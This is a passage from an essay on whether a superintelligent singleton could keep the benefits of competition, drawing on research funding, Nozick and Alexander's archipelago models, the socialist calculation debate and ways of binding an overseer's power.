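Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Doctors had suspected since the 1870s that bacteria might cause ulcers, and several had seen bacteria in the stomach. In 1954 a prominent American specialist, Palmer, examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers lost interest in the idea and concentrated on stomach acid. Robin Warren found the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they cause most ulcers.

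Zollman argues that Palmer's study was too influential. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, dispute this and deny that the case shows harm from too much communication. They also think better examples may be hard to find in the history of science.

The case shows another problem, whichever side is right. Palmer used a standard stain that does not show these bacteria well, while Warren used a silver stain that does. A failed trial is evidence against only the version of the idea it tested. Someone who believes in the idea will look for a different stain, and may know from experience which details matter. A funder paying only for information is likely to record a failure and move on.

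A singleton could tell its agents to act as if they believed in an idea, but it would have to choose how long they should persist and which changes they should try. Real believers make those choices using knowledge they often cannot explain to a funder. They also use that knowledge to explain away genuine failures, so an overseer needs to limit their spending without directing it.

### Handing over the decision

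The geneticist Mario Capecchi had that kind of freedom by accident. In 1980 he asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to change chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought there was almost no chance that new DNA would reach its matching place among a cell's genes. The NIH gave him the grant anyway, and he put almost all his effort into the project they had rejected. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it. He says his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had good results by the deadline.

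In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide from effective control over a decision. The NIH had the right to choose projects, but Capecchi had effective control because nobody watched his daily work. In their model, a boss and a subordinate both look for good projects, and the boss overrules the subordinate whenever she knows enough. The subordinate puts less effort into looking if he expects to be overruled. If his effort is proportional to the chance that his findings will count, a boss who knows enough 50% of the time cuts his effort by 50%, and one who knows enough 90% of the time cuts it by 90%.

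A superintelligent singleton might never be too busy to interfere, so it would have to give up the right to decide as well. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests this is worthwhile when the subordinate's initiative is valuable and the two want fairly similar things. But like Oticon's managers, the singleton could take the decision back.

Capecchi's reviewers were not unusually cautious. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined more than 100,000 R01s, the NIH's standard research grants, from 1980 to 2015. It measured risk in four ways, including how far the work departed from the scientist's earlier research. On all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants markedly less often, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. An experiment reported in *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly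 than its strengths did.

Taking a simple average of reviewers' scores adds to the problem. Agencies typically do this, according to *Choose Your Moments*, and novel ideas are less likely to receive high marks from everyone. Suppose five reviewers give one proposal 10, 9, 3, 3 and 3, and another 7, 7, 6, 6 and 6. The second, safer proposal wins by 6.4 to 5.6, although no reviewer thought it was excellent.

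A funder can respond by setting money aside for risky work. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) doubt that this achieves much unless the funder also reforms its reviews. The high-risk programmes run by the NIH director's office make up only a small part of its spending. The NIH also offers many smaller exploratory grants, but researchers use these to prepare for an R01 application, so they have a strong reason to publish quickly. Even when money is earmarked for unusual ideas, the same kinds of reviewers may still decide which ideas qualify.

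Lotteries take part of the decision away from reviewers. In the usual design, reviewers reject clearly weak applications and sometimes accept a few outstanding ones, and the funder draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some exploratory grants. A funder can also weight the draw, so that ideas it likes have a better chance but others can still be funded. This suits a singleton that doubts its own rankings, because it can give an idea a small chance without pretending to find it convincing.

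But a lottery would not have helped Capecchi's third project if reviewers had first removed everything they considered hopeless. Lotteries are also bad at sustaining long projects. If an idea needs three successive grants and has a one-in-five chance in each draw, its chance of getting all three is less than 1%. A funder that uses lotteries for difficult research should therefore hold fewer draws and award larger, longer grants.

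### Longer grants for people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation, gives selected scientists long-term support and lets them change direction without asking permission. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared it with the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| | HHMI | NIH R01 grants |
|---|---|---|
| What it funds | A person | A specific project |
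| Usual length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| Early failure | Reviewers are fairly tolerant | Renewal is difficult |
| If support ends | Two more years of funding while the laboratory adjusts | The grant ends |

Gustavo Manso, whose theory underlies the comparison, argues that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate early failure, reward long-term success, and commit to not stopping a project after poor early results, even if stopping would then look efficient. Suppose a researcher values keeping a laboratory at 100. A safe project guarantees renewal, so it is worth 100 to the researcher. A bold project succeeds 30% of the time and brings an extra 50 in recognition when it does. The bold project is worth 45 if failure closes the laboratory, but 115 if the laboratory is secure for the first term.

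Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with researchers who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended mainly on the NIH. They adjusted for differences in earlier success, funding and other characteristics. HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected, and 97% more in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics changed more, and NIH reviewers scored their proposals less favourably than the comparison group's.

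The two groups performed similarly for about three years after the appointments. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder that judged the programme after three might have closed it.

HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its selectors may have recognised people who were about to do bold work anyway. The higher rate of failures makes it less likely that they had just picked rising stars, but does not rule it out. HHMI scientists also had more money than NIH-funded scientists, and did not publish more papers per dollar. The results are good evidence that this combination of money, time and freedom encourages exploration among scientists who have already proved themselves. They cannot show whether it would work for unknown newcomers, and Azoulay and colleagues are unsure how easily anyone could expand the programme.

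Manso's advice seems to conflict with the need to let losers fail, because a funder must promise to stop if it wants to prevent endless rescues, but must also promise not to stop too soon if it wants to encourage exploration. It can keep both promises by giving a fixed grant that it neither withdraws early nor adds to when the money runs out. HHMI did something similar, ending support for 15.5% of the scientists at their first review and 28.3% of the remainder at their second. Scientific achievement during the previous term predicted the second decision but not the first.

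A singleton could set up many such funds and let each choose people by different rules. It would need to protect some of them from its own budget decisions, because one change by a dominant funder can affect a whole field. In 2025 the number of researchers who won R01 grants from the NIH fell from 7,720 to 5,885, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. The success rate of early-career researchers dropped from 26% to 19%, although nobody had decided that their ideas were worse. More of them had applied, and the NIH had to pay for multi-year grants in a single sum, which left less money for new ones.

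A singleton could also find out which rules work by assigning them at random. Azoulay (2023) proposes randomised trials of changes to NIH peer review that might reduce or reverse the penalty for risk. Such trials would take years, because the benefits of greater freedom appeared late in the HHMI study. They would also need to measure success without relying on the reviewers whose judgement was in question, for example by checking whether other scientists later built on the work.

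## Could people still try out different ways of living?

Only people who live together can test a new kind of family, religion or economy. In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic case for letting them try, John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to make "experiments of living" at their own risk, as long as they did not injure others.

One of Mill's arguments is that people are fallible, so they should find out what a way of life is worth by letting those who believe in it try it. He expected few experiments to improve on custom, but thought human life would stagnate without those few.

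Mill also thought variety was good in itself. He argued that if a person has reasonable sense and experience, their own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if another way would be better in theory. Nobody expects one pair of boots to fit everyone, and people differ more in character than in the shape of their feet. They also develop judgement only by making choices.

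If a superintelligent singleton could predict how each way of life would turn out, people would have less need to try them in order to learn, but the argument that variety is good in itself would still hold. Mill imagines someone whom others guide safely along a good path, and asks what that person would be worth as a human being. Protecting variety for its own sake only requires an overseer to give people room to live differently, while learning from it also requires that others can change how they live in response to the results.

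### A framework for many utopias

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) bases a plan for a whole society on the case for variety. Nozick lists people as different as Picasso, Moses and Elizabeth Taylor, and does not believe that one kind of community could be best for them all. Even if one were, he doubts that anybody could design it in advance. He prefers what he calls a filter, in which many groups set up communities and people leave or change the ones they dislike. Some communities die out, while others flourish and people copy them. A filter requires less knowledge than designing a community in advance, and people can retry a rejected idea when conditions change.

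Communities inside this framework may be very strict. One could ban certain books or divide all income equally, and it would not have to let members opt out of its rules and stay. A central body would stop communities from invading one another, settle their disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick equates the framework with a minimal state, which protects people's rights and does little else.

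Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) imagines a similar world with a stronger centre. Groups of like-minded people settle islands under their own charters. A central government called UniGov stops wars and cross-border pollution, and keeps out media that an island does not want. It gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave, and a ship to any group large enough to settle an empty island. It also collects taxes, regulates how parents bring up children and runs a capital that admits everybody.

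UniGov is close to a singleton as Bostrom defines it. It controls taxation and new territory, and no island can defy it, although Alexander mentions a "barbaric" world outside the Archipelago. Nozick's minimal state would also come close if it covered the whole world and had no rival, though it would do much less with its power. Both plans therefore add some detail to Bostrom's claim that a singleton could contain many kinds of society.

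A forum critique, *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, asks who would control UniGov's army, choose its teachers and write the curriculum. The islanders seem to pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. Defenders reply in the comments that Alexander offered a model for judging whether real decisions would bring us closer to such a world. That is a fair defense of Alexander, but a real singleton would still have to answer these questions. Nozick also leaves them open, saying he has nothing special to add to the literature on checks and balances.

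*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* argues that the more we need a central body, the fewer tasks we should give it. Its example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and would lose its credibility in Iran if activists used it to promote feminism there. It describes UniGov's only task as protecting the right to leave. Yet Alexander's own list shows that people can only really leave if UniGov also inspects families, teaches children, pays for travel, and collects taxes to fund all this.

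### Children who did not choose

Children born into a community with strict rules never agreed to them, even if their parents did. Nozick says somebody must ensure that children learn about the alternatives, and admits that a community may not want its young people to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Alexander would require every child to take a class from a UniGov representative about the other islands and how to leave.

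The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives a more tolerant answer in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He thinks groups should be free to live by their own rules, however illiberal, as long as members may leave, and that groups do not have to prepare children for life elsewhere. In his view, a person who is poor or knows of no other life is still free to go if nobody stops them. Kukathas accepts that some children will suffer under this rule, but he does not trust the state to judge which groups are raising their children wrongly.

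Susan Moller Okin objected in 2002 that girls in many traditional groups receive less schooling and marry young, so those with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. The objection is strong because the ability to leave is supposed to protect members from everything else a group may do to them.

In 1972, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because he thought the courts should have asked the children what they wanted. Roughly 85% of Amish children now join the church as adults. We can't tell from this figure alone whether they stay because they like the life or because they feel unprepared for any other.

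Kukathas would spread authority among many bodies, none of them supreme, so that one body's mistake would not bind everyone. A singleton cannot offer that safeguard. If it taught every child the same class, it might also make the islands more alike. Mill feared that education would do this by bringing people under common influences. The singleton could reduce the danger by guaranteeing only literacy, a widely spoken language and knowledge of how to leave, and letting several independent bodies teach the rest.

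### What leaving costs

A community can treat its members worse when leaving is harder for them, as with Tiebout's towns. Alexander doubts that exit rights alone would achieve much. Americans can move easily between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons, because property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are.

The philosopher Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) sorts the burdens of leaving by whether a state can properly do anything about them. The first three rows below follow his division, and the last two add burdens that matter especially to people who grew up in a closed community.

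| Cost of leaving | Example | What an overseer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Losing membership itself | A believer can no longer take part in the rites | Nothing |
| Friends and relatives break off contact | The community shuns a former member | Help leavers find one another, since nobody can order people to be friends |
| Punishment through work or trade | Members boycott a leaver's shop | Forbid it or make the group pay compensation |
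| Having no money | The community owns all property in common | Pay a leaving grant |
| Lacking language or skills | A child grows up speaking only the group's language | Teach every child before adulthood |

Common property creates a hard case. The Hutterites, a Christian group that farms in colonies in North America, own nearly everything together. A Manitoba colony expelled several members who had joined another church, and the expelled members asked for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused their claim in 1970 because they had agreed to the colony's rules.

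The court's decision left the men with very little after years of work, but requiring a colony to pay leavers their share could destroy it. Suppose 100 members own land worth 10 million, and the colony must pay each leaver 100,000. If ten leave together and the colony can sell land quickly only at half price, it must sell land worth 2 million. The other 90 then own about 89,000 each, so everyone has a reason to leave early, as in a bank run. A grant from the overseer would avoid this, but the public would have to pay for it.

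People who leave a community may also owe something. Nozick gives the example of a person who trained at the community's expense after promising to use the skills there. In the Archipelago, parents might raise children on an island with high taxes and excellent schools, then move away to avoid the taxes. Alexander would charge an extra tax to people who leave. The money would perhaps go to UniGov, so that a lesbian who fled a hostile island would not have to subsidise it, though she would still have to pay the tax.

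Nozick and Alexander disagree about whether people can give up the right to leave. Nozick thinks a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. UniGov would not let anyone stop a person from leaving, and Alexander says it would burn the city of any community that tried. Taken literally, this punishment would destroy the homes of the people it was meant to free. A singleton with good surveillance could punish only those responsible.

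### Which communities last?

Nineteenth-century America had something like an archipelago of communes, with cheap land and a government that mostly left them alone. The anthropologist Richard Sosis (2000) compared 200 of these communes, 88 religious and 112 secular. Twenty years after their founding, 39% of the religious communes survived, compared with only 6% of the secular ones. If the closure rate had been constant, about 5% of the surviving religious communes and 13% of the surviving secular ones would have closed each year.

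In 2003 Sosis and Eric Bressler studied the rules of 83 communes, such as bans on alcohol and limits on contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more demanding rules lasted longer, but secular ones did not. Demanding rules may discourage people who would take more than they give, and shared belief may make the sacrifices seem worthwhile.

A community can also last because leaving it is hard. Several long-lived religious communes consisted of German-speaking immigrants who held their property in common, so people who left had no money and had to get by in a foreign language. A community's survival is therefore weak evidence that its members were happy. If an overseer made leaving easy everywhere, some communities that depended on trapped members might close, but so might others that only work when members commit for years.

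The economist Ran Abramitzky found that communities that share equally have trouble keeping their most skilled members when people can easily leave. Israel's kibbutzim traditionally paid everyone the same, and their more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. The kibbutzim that stayed closest to equal sharing tended to be wealthier, so their members had more to lose by leaving. Equal sharing might therefore fail even if it appeals to most people, because the highest earners could do better elsewhere.

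A host government can also end an experiment. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that let private investors set up zones with their own regulations, courts and taxes. Próspera, a charter city on the island of Roatán, opened under this law in 2020. Businesses there could choose regulations from various countries or propose their own. Supporters saw a chance to test better institutions, while some people in a neighbouring village feared losing their land.

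After an election, the Honduran congress unanimously repealed the law in 2022, and the supreme court ruled in 2024 that the zones were unconstitutional. Próspera's company argued that it had a 50-year guarantee and claimed nearly $11 billion at an international tribunal. Honduran voters had good reason to want a say over land in their own country, but an investor in an experiment also needs to know that the rules will last. Próspera could at least take its case to a tribunal outside Honduras, whereas a charter city under a singleton would have no outside tribunal to appeal to.

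### Experiments that endanger everyone

Mill and Nozick would both stop a community from harming outsiders, but they leave open what counts as harm. Alexander contrasts a strict principle, which forbids only violence and theft, with a loose one that also covers indirect damage to society. He warns that the loose principle lets every group argue for banning its opponents. Yet UniGov applies a version of the loose principle at each island's border when it protects against unwanted media. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later held that a society may use force only to uphold a basic layer of ethics made up of negative rights, which protect people from interference.

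Even a strict rule is demanding when experiments pose small risks to everybody. Suppose 1,000 communities each run an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing all humans. Each community could call its own risk trivial, but together the experiments would have about a 63% chance of killing everyone within 1,000 years. An overseer would have to limit the total risk, either by banning some experiments or by rationing the risk among communities. It would also have to inspect any community able to make dangerous weapons, however private its way of life.

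By definition, people under a singleton could not try living beyond its control. Nozick accepts a similar limit when he says the framework should stay voluntary permanently, although he would leave its details open and might try slightly different frameworks in different parts of a country. Regional variation would help a singleton test its own rules, but only those it was willing to vary.

### Keeping options open

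Some philosophers would postpone humanity's largest choices instead of leaving them to whichever way of life outcompetes the others. Toby Ord (2020) and William MacAskill (2022) propose a "long reflection", in which a society safe from catastrophe would debate what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before settling other star systems.

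MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, also recommends experiments such as charter cities, along with freer migration so that people can choose among the results. He recognises a paradox, because society may need to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making one set of values permanent.

In a 2026 essay, MacAskill called his goal "viatopia", a state of society well placed to steer itself towards a very good outcome. He suggests it would include material abundance, low risk of catastrophe and better collective decisions. Formally, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

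In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib object that both proposals sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. Free societies tend to grow, and growth changes them radically. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years. To prevent change on that scale while people reflected, somebody would have to block even modest growth, and perhaps ban AI development and the settlement of space. But if free societies are already reflecting as they grow, it is unclear what the proposal adds.

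A defender could reply that MacAskill wants to delay only irreversible acts, so most growth could continue. But Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that many small choices combine into changes that nobody can practically reverse, and that preventing these would take far more intrusive control than preventing a few extreme risks. His argument leaves the long reflection a narrower role. A singleton could delay a few identifiable steps, such as sending out the first interstellar colonies, without stopping change in ordinary life, though it would need great power to enforce even that delay.

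Goldstein and Salib also imagine a superintelligent AI that reflects on humanity's behalf, perhaps fitting millions of years of thought into an hour. Requiring society to obey its conclusions would be illiberal, but people might not be convinced if the AI could only argue for them in public. Under Mill's argument from learning, the AI's conclusions would be good ones for volunteers to test.

One objection to viatopia concerns its threshold. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power permanently, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the best possible and otherwise achieving nothing, for an average of 10%. Keeping markets and democracy would guarantee 45%. Only the coup could reach a formal viatopia, although it is much worse on average. MacAskill's definition does not require anyone to maximise the chance of reaching the threshold, so a viatopian can consistently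 choose the 45%. But people who treat the threshold as a goal may be tempted to gamble, and the example is a good reason to compare institutions by their average results.

### Can a way of life prove itself on a reserve?

Mill credited Europe's progress to its variety of "paths". People on each path wanted to force everyone else onto it, but they rarely succeeded for long, and in time each group accepted what was good in the others. His history is a broad generalization, but it shows he expected experiments in living to change the societies around them. Nozick similarly expects people to copy successful communities. If a singleton confined each way of life to a fixed territory, it would preserve the variety Mill valued in itself, but people would lose much of what he hoped they would learn from each other.

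A small trial can still show that a way of life is possible and that some people want it, but not whether it would suit most others. If one person in a hundred would enjoy a silent, celibate farming community, its volunteers may be delighted with it even though it would make most people miserable. Other experiments fail because they are too small. A new currency or legal system might need a million users before it works well, so its failure among 5,000 people would prove little.

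The Archipelago's border rules let a community refuse almost all contact with other ways of life. This protects unusual communities from pressure to conform, but it also stops the people inside from learning that a neighbour has found something better. In a closed community, the compulsory class for children is the main way for good ideas to get in, and UniGov decides what it teaches.

The spread of a way of life doesn't always show that it is good. Farming displaced foraging even though early farmers may have lived worse, and high birth rates can have a similar effect today. The Amish grew from about 6,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would number about 400 million in another 200 years, regardless of what everyone else preferred. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, could grow only by attracting converts and taking in children,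 and they have almost disappeared. Neither group's size shows how many people would choose its way of life if they could compare it with others.

A singleton could let communities grow or shrink according to how many adults chose to live in them, without anyone having to judge the communities' beliefs. Each adult would have a share of land and public money that moved with them from one community to another. Children would receive their share on reaching adulthood and could then use it anywhere. Large families would still give a community an advantage if most of their children stayed, so the singleton might also have to limit how much land a growing population could claim.

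Such a rule would give the experiments real consequences, but the singleton would find it hard to keep following. If half of humanity chose a way of life that the singleton thought mistaken, it would have to keep transferring land to the people who lived that way.

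## What keeps the overseer honest when it has no rivals?

Nobody could force a singleton to keep transferring land to people whose way of life it thought mistaken. Rivalry inside the system may discipline firms, cities and laboratories, because people can leave one for another. But the overseer decides what counts as success, who may compete and what happens to the losers, and nobody can leave it for another. If it chooses the wrong measure of success, competitors will pursue the wrong goal. No rival will replace it if it decays, as Hanson fears a world government might.

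### Finding prices without a market

Economists have argued about a similar problem for a century. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) traces the argument to Ludwig von Mises, who in 1920 challenged the idea that a state owning every factory, machine and piece of land could use them rationally. A planner choosing between a bridge and a longer road can count the tons of steel and hours of work each requires, but cannot add tons to hours without prices. If nobody buys or sells steel, no price can reflect actual conditions, according to the Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*.

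Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a socialist state could imitate the market. Households would choose their own jobs and purchases. A Central Planning Board would set the prices of machines and materials. Managers would treat these prices as fixed, use the cheapest method available, and expand output until one more unit cost as much as its price. The board would raise a price when it saw a shortage and lower it when it saw a surplus.

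Suppose that at a price of P, factories want 170 − P tons of steel and mills supply 30 + P. At a starting price of 50, the shortage is 40 tons. If the board adds 1 to the price for every 4 tons of shortage, the price goes to 60, then 65, then 67.5, and approaches 70, where supply equals demand. The board can find this price without knowing either formula.

Hayek answered in 1940, in an essay reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*, that this might be reasonable if conditions hardly changed. In the example, if demand grows by 20 tons each round, the right price and the board's price both rise by 10, so the board never catches up and the shortage stays at 40 tons. A clever board could allow for steady growth, but most changes are less predictable. The board would also struggle to price ships and special machines, which firms make to order, because there would be no regular market where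 it could observe a shortage.

Lange told managers to use the cheapest method. Hayek's deeper objection was that somebody has to discover that method, and it is often not the person already running the plant. In a market, a newcomer with a cheaper method can risk some money and undercut everyone else. If the board fixes the price, the newcomer must first convince the board that the method is cheaper. Lange's scheme therefore fails the second test of genuine competition, that newcomers can enter without the overseer approving their idea.

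Under this arrangement, which Hayek called "quasi-competition", the board would also have to judge whether managers could have done better. He expected managers to care more about being able to justify a decision than about being right. Investment raised the same problem, because the board would have to decide whether to believe someone who promised to earn more from a machine than its present user. The managers would own nothing, so the official who approved their plans would be the one really responsible.

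He admitted that general arguments could not show how much output such a system would lose. No country has run Lange's scheme in full, so history does not settle the question either.

### Borrowing prices from rivals

The Soviet Union and its allies faced this problem when they traded with one another. Each country's planners set its domestic prices separately, so those prices were a poor guide to what goods were worth. From 1958 the members of Comecon, the bloc's economic organisation, based their trade prices on capitalist world-market prices, averaged over several past years partly to remove what they regarded as the effects of speculation. From 1975 they updated the average every year, and soon based it on the previous five years.

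Averaging kept prices stable but made them lag behind the market. If oil costs 3 for four years and 12 in the fifth, the five-year average is 4.8, so buyers will treat oil as 60% cheaper than it is. Similarly, after the oil shock of 1973–74, the Soviet Union sold oil to its allies for years at less than the world price. Machines were harder to price than oil because they differed in quality, and negotiators could argue about which Western machine to use for comparison.

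The planners' use of world prices does not prove that they could not have calculated prices themselves, because world prices were also a neutral standard that a small country could cite when bargaining with the Soviet Union. But those prices carried information from markets that the planners did not control. If communist planners had governed every country, they would have had no outside markets from which to take prices.

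A singleton would have no independent country whose market prices it could copy. It could let one region trade freely and use that region's prices instead, but those prices would mostly reflect what goods were worth to the people there. The singleton could also change the region's rules whenever it disliked the prices.

### Would a superintelligence need a market?

Some objections to Lange depend on human limits. The economist Vilfredo Pareto calculated that an economy of 100 people and 700 goods would require 70,699 equations, which he thought practically impossible to solve. A modern computer could solve that many. Hayek himself did not think it logically impossible for an all-knowing authority to correct every price at once.

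Goldstein and Salib distinguish aggregating information from eliciting it in order to judge how much AI would change. Aggregation means combining what people already know and can report, and AI could make this much easier. Elicitation means getting people to reveal things they cannot easily put into words. A shopper may be unable to say how much a quieter washing machine is worth to her, but she can choose between two machines at different prices. Goldstein and Salib also draw a stronger view from Hayek, that the shopper has no settled answer until she chooses.

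This argument supports real choices more than private ownership. Households in Lange's model would also choose among products, and a superintelligence could learn a lot by varying prices in shops. It would have more trouble learning what a producer might discover if allowed to risk money on an idea the overseer had rejected.

A superintelligence could also try to write rules that reward people for telling the truth. Maskin and Xu say the socialist calculation debate was a major inspiration for mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules. But the rules work only if people trust the overseer to follow them after it has heard their answers. The ratchet effect, in which a planner raises the targets of those who show they can produce more, gives people a reason to doubt that it will.

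Goldstein and Salib also argue that even a planner with perfect information cannot make everyone better off than an ideal market does. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Under certain assumptions, every competitive market equilibrium is efficient in this sense, and a government can reach any other efficient outcome by redistributing wealth first and then letting people trade. At most, a planner might achieve the same result at a lower running cost.

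The argument is valid, but it assumes there are no market failures, such as monopolies or harm to third parties. A destructive race is a failure of this kind, because each rival's effort harms the others, so the argument assumes away the main reason for wanting a singleton. Goldstein and Salib accept that market failures matter, but think that taxes, liability and competition law can deal with them, and that AI will make bargaining cheaper.

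The argument also does not show that a planner would do worse. If an ideal planner and an ideal market produce the same allocation, the choice between them depends on how each falls short in practice. In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts give an example of markets falling short.

Two people each demand a share of a dollar. They get what they demand if the total is no more than a dollar, and otherwise both get nothing. If each demands the whole dollar, neither can gain by changing only their own demand, so they may stay stuck and waste the dollar. When the two are a buyer and a seller, adding a second seller who competes for the buyer's business removes almost all such failures. Markets can therefore waste a lot when two parties can deal only with each other, and a little rivalry can greatly reduce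 that waste.

A central authority can sometimes avoid these costs too. In 1980 the diamond company De Beers supplied 80% to 85% of the world market. It sorted rough stones into boxes and offered each buyer a box at a fixed price. Buyers could inspect their boxes but not haggle, and those who refused a box were not invited back. The system saved buyers from valuing stones they would never cut, but it also shows how much power a dominant seller has over its customers.

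### Lobbying the overseer

Once an authority can change results, contestants have a reason to try to influence it instead of improving their products. Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses "influence costs". These include the time people spend lobbying, the bad decisions that result, and whatever the organisation gives up to limit lobbying.

To avoid these problems and still intervene when it would help, an overseer must have the authority to intervene, want to do so only when appropriate, and be able to consider and reject requests without changing how people behave. Milgrom and Roberts think no real organisation meets all three conditions. A benevolent superintelligence might meet the first two, but the third is harder because people will prepare requests if they know that a good case might succeed.

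Suppose an overseer has to choose between two laboratories. One would produce results worth 100 and the other 60, but the overseer doesn't know which. If it draws lots, it gets 80 on average. If it hears both cases, it chooses correctly nine times in ten and gets 96 on average. But if each laboratory spends 10 on its case, the net result is only 76, so the lottery is better even though it picks the better laboratory less often.

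A superintelligence that could identify the better laboratory without hearing from either would avoid this loss. But the people who know most about a new idea usually have a stake in it, so the overseer often has to learn from those who want to influence it. Powell argues in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* that rigid practices can be the best response to lobbying even when they otherwise look inefficient. Nobody gains by trying to persuade an official if a rule leaves that official no choice.

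Milgrom and Roberts point out that an organisation that limits its authority to intervene must give up some good interventions along with the bad ones. If rigid rules bind a singleton, the good interventions it gives up might include stopping a race that could kill everyone.

### The power to step in later

Bostrom argues that a singleton would not have to prohibit novelty and experiment, because it could intervene later to protect its constitution if something turned malignant. The singleton therefore risks less by permitting experiments, but its permission is also less valuable to people because the singleton can withdraw it.

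Suppose a new kind of community costs 60 to found and then brings its founders 10 a year for ten years. If nobody interferes, they gain 40. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the overseer will close the community before that year's income arrives, they can expect only about 59 in total, so they will not start. An overseer could therefore discourage nearly every such experiment without closing any, and its record would look tolerant.

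If the yearly chance of closure is one in a hundred, the founders expect to receive about 95 and will go ahead. An overseer can therefore keep some power to intervene and still encourage experiments, as long as people believe it will seldom use that power. Refusing rescues and leaving a firm's units alone depend on the same belief in its restraint. A permanent ban on intervention is harder to justify, because one experiment in many thousands might start a catastrophic race.

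Bostrom also says that a stable singleton must prevent internal challenges to its constitution. Preventing them protects everyone's rights if the constitution is good, but it would keep a bad constitution in place just as effectively.

### Binding the overseer

A fixed constitution could list the few activities that the overseer may stop and protect everything else, but its drafters would have to foresee the dangers. In 1930 they might have banned poison gas, but they would not have known to ban nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. They could instead ban "any contest that endangers humanity", but whoever interpreted that phrase would have much of the discretion the constitution was meant to remove.

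A constitution could also require a year's notice before any new prohibition. This would work for tax rules, but a danger that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold while the overseer waited. Requiring the overseer to compensate founders for the income they lost to a prohibition would let them invest with confidence without delaying the prohibition. But an overseer that controls taxation would pay with taxpayers' money, and full compensation would encourage ventures that it was likely to ban.

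People might inspect a machine overseer's code to confirm, for example, that it would refuse rescues. To rely on that inspection, they would need proof that the code would make the overseer keep its promise, that the overseer was running that code, and that it could not replace the code or get another machine to break the rule. Researchers have proved such things only for much simpler systems. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification, but seL4 had only about 8,700 lines of code and needed no judgement about what was dangerous.

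Even when code works as written, people may override it if the result is bad. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO, a fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network and treated its code as the final agreement. Someone exploited a flaw to take about a third of the money. Within five weeks, most of the network had switched to a new version of its records that reversed the loss. People who objected kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, but objectors under a singleton would have no second network. Designers could prevent every such override, but then the overseer could not stop a race that its code fails to recognise. Any override they allow would make the overseer's promise depend on whoever controls that override.

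Under a separation of powers, several bodies would have to agree before the overseer could intervene. Suppose each of three bodies recognises a dangerous race 90% of the time, mistakes harmless rivalry for one 20% of the time, and errs independently of the others.

| Who must agree | Dangerous races stopped | Harmless rivalries stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body acting alone | 90% | 20% |
| Two of three | 97% | 10% |
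| All three | 73% | 1% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree before stopping a race improves on a single body in both respects, but requiring all three to agree lets more than a quarter of dangerous races continue. The majority rule does take time. The bodies also need different designs, because identical bodies would add no more than copies of one reviewer do. Each body must be unable to dismiss the others or cut off their funds.

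An overseer could also run randomised trials of its own policies. It might choose half its provinces by lottery, promise not to intervene in certain kinds of business there, and compare the results with the other half. This would test whether its interventions help, rather than relying on the overseer's own judgment. But small effects would be hard to detect. With 200 provinces whose growth rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, intervention would have to change growth by about 0.8 points for the overseer to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level.

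The overseer would still choose what to measure, so an independent body should choose some of the outcomes to be measured and publish the results. Trials are also unsuitable for rules against catastrophic races, because a weapon developed in a province without the rule could kill people everywhere. The overseer would have to exempt those rules from trials, and it could then try to extend the exemption to other policies.

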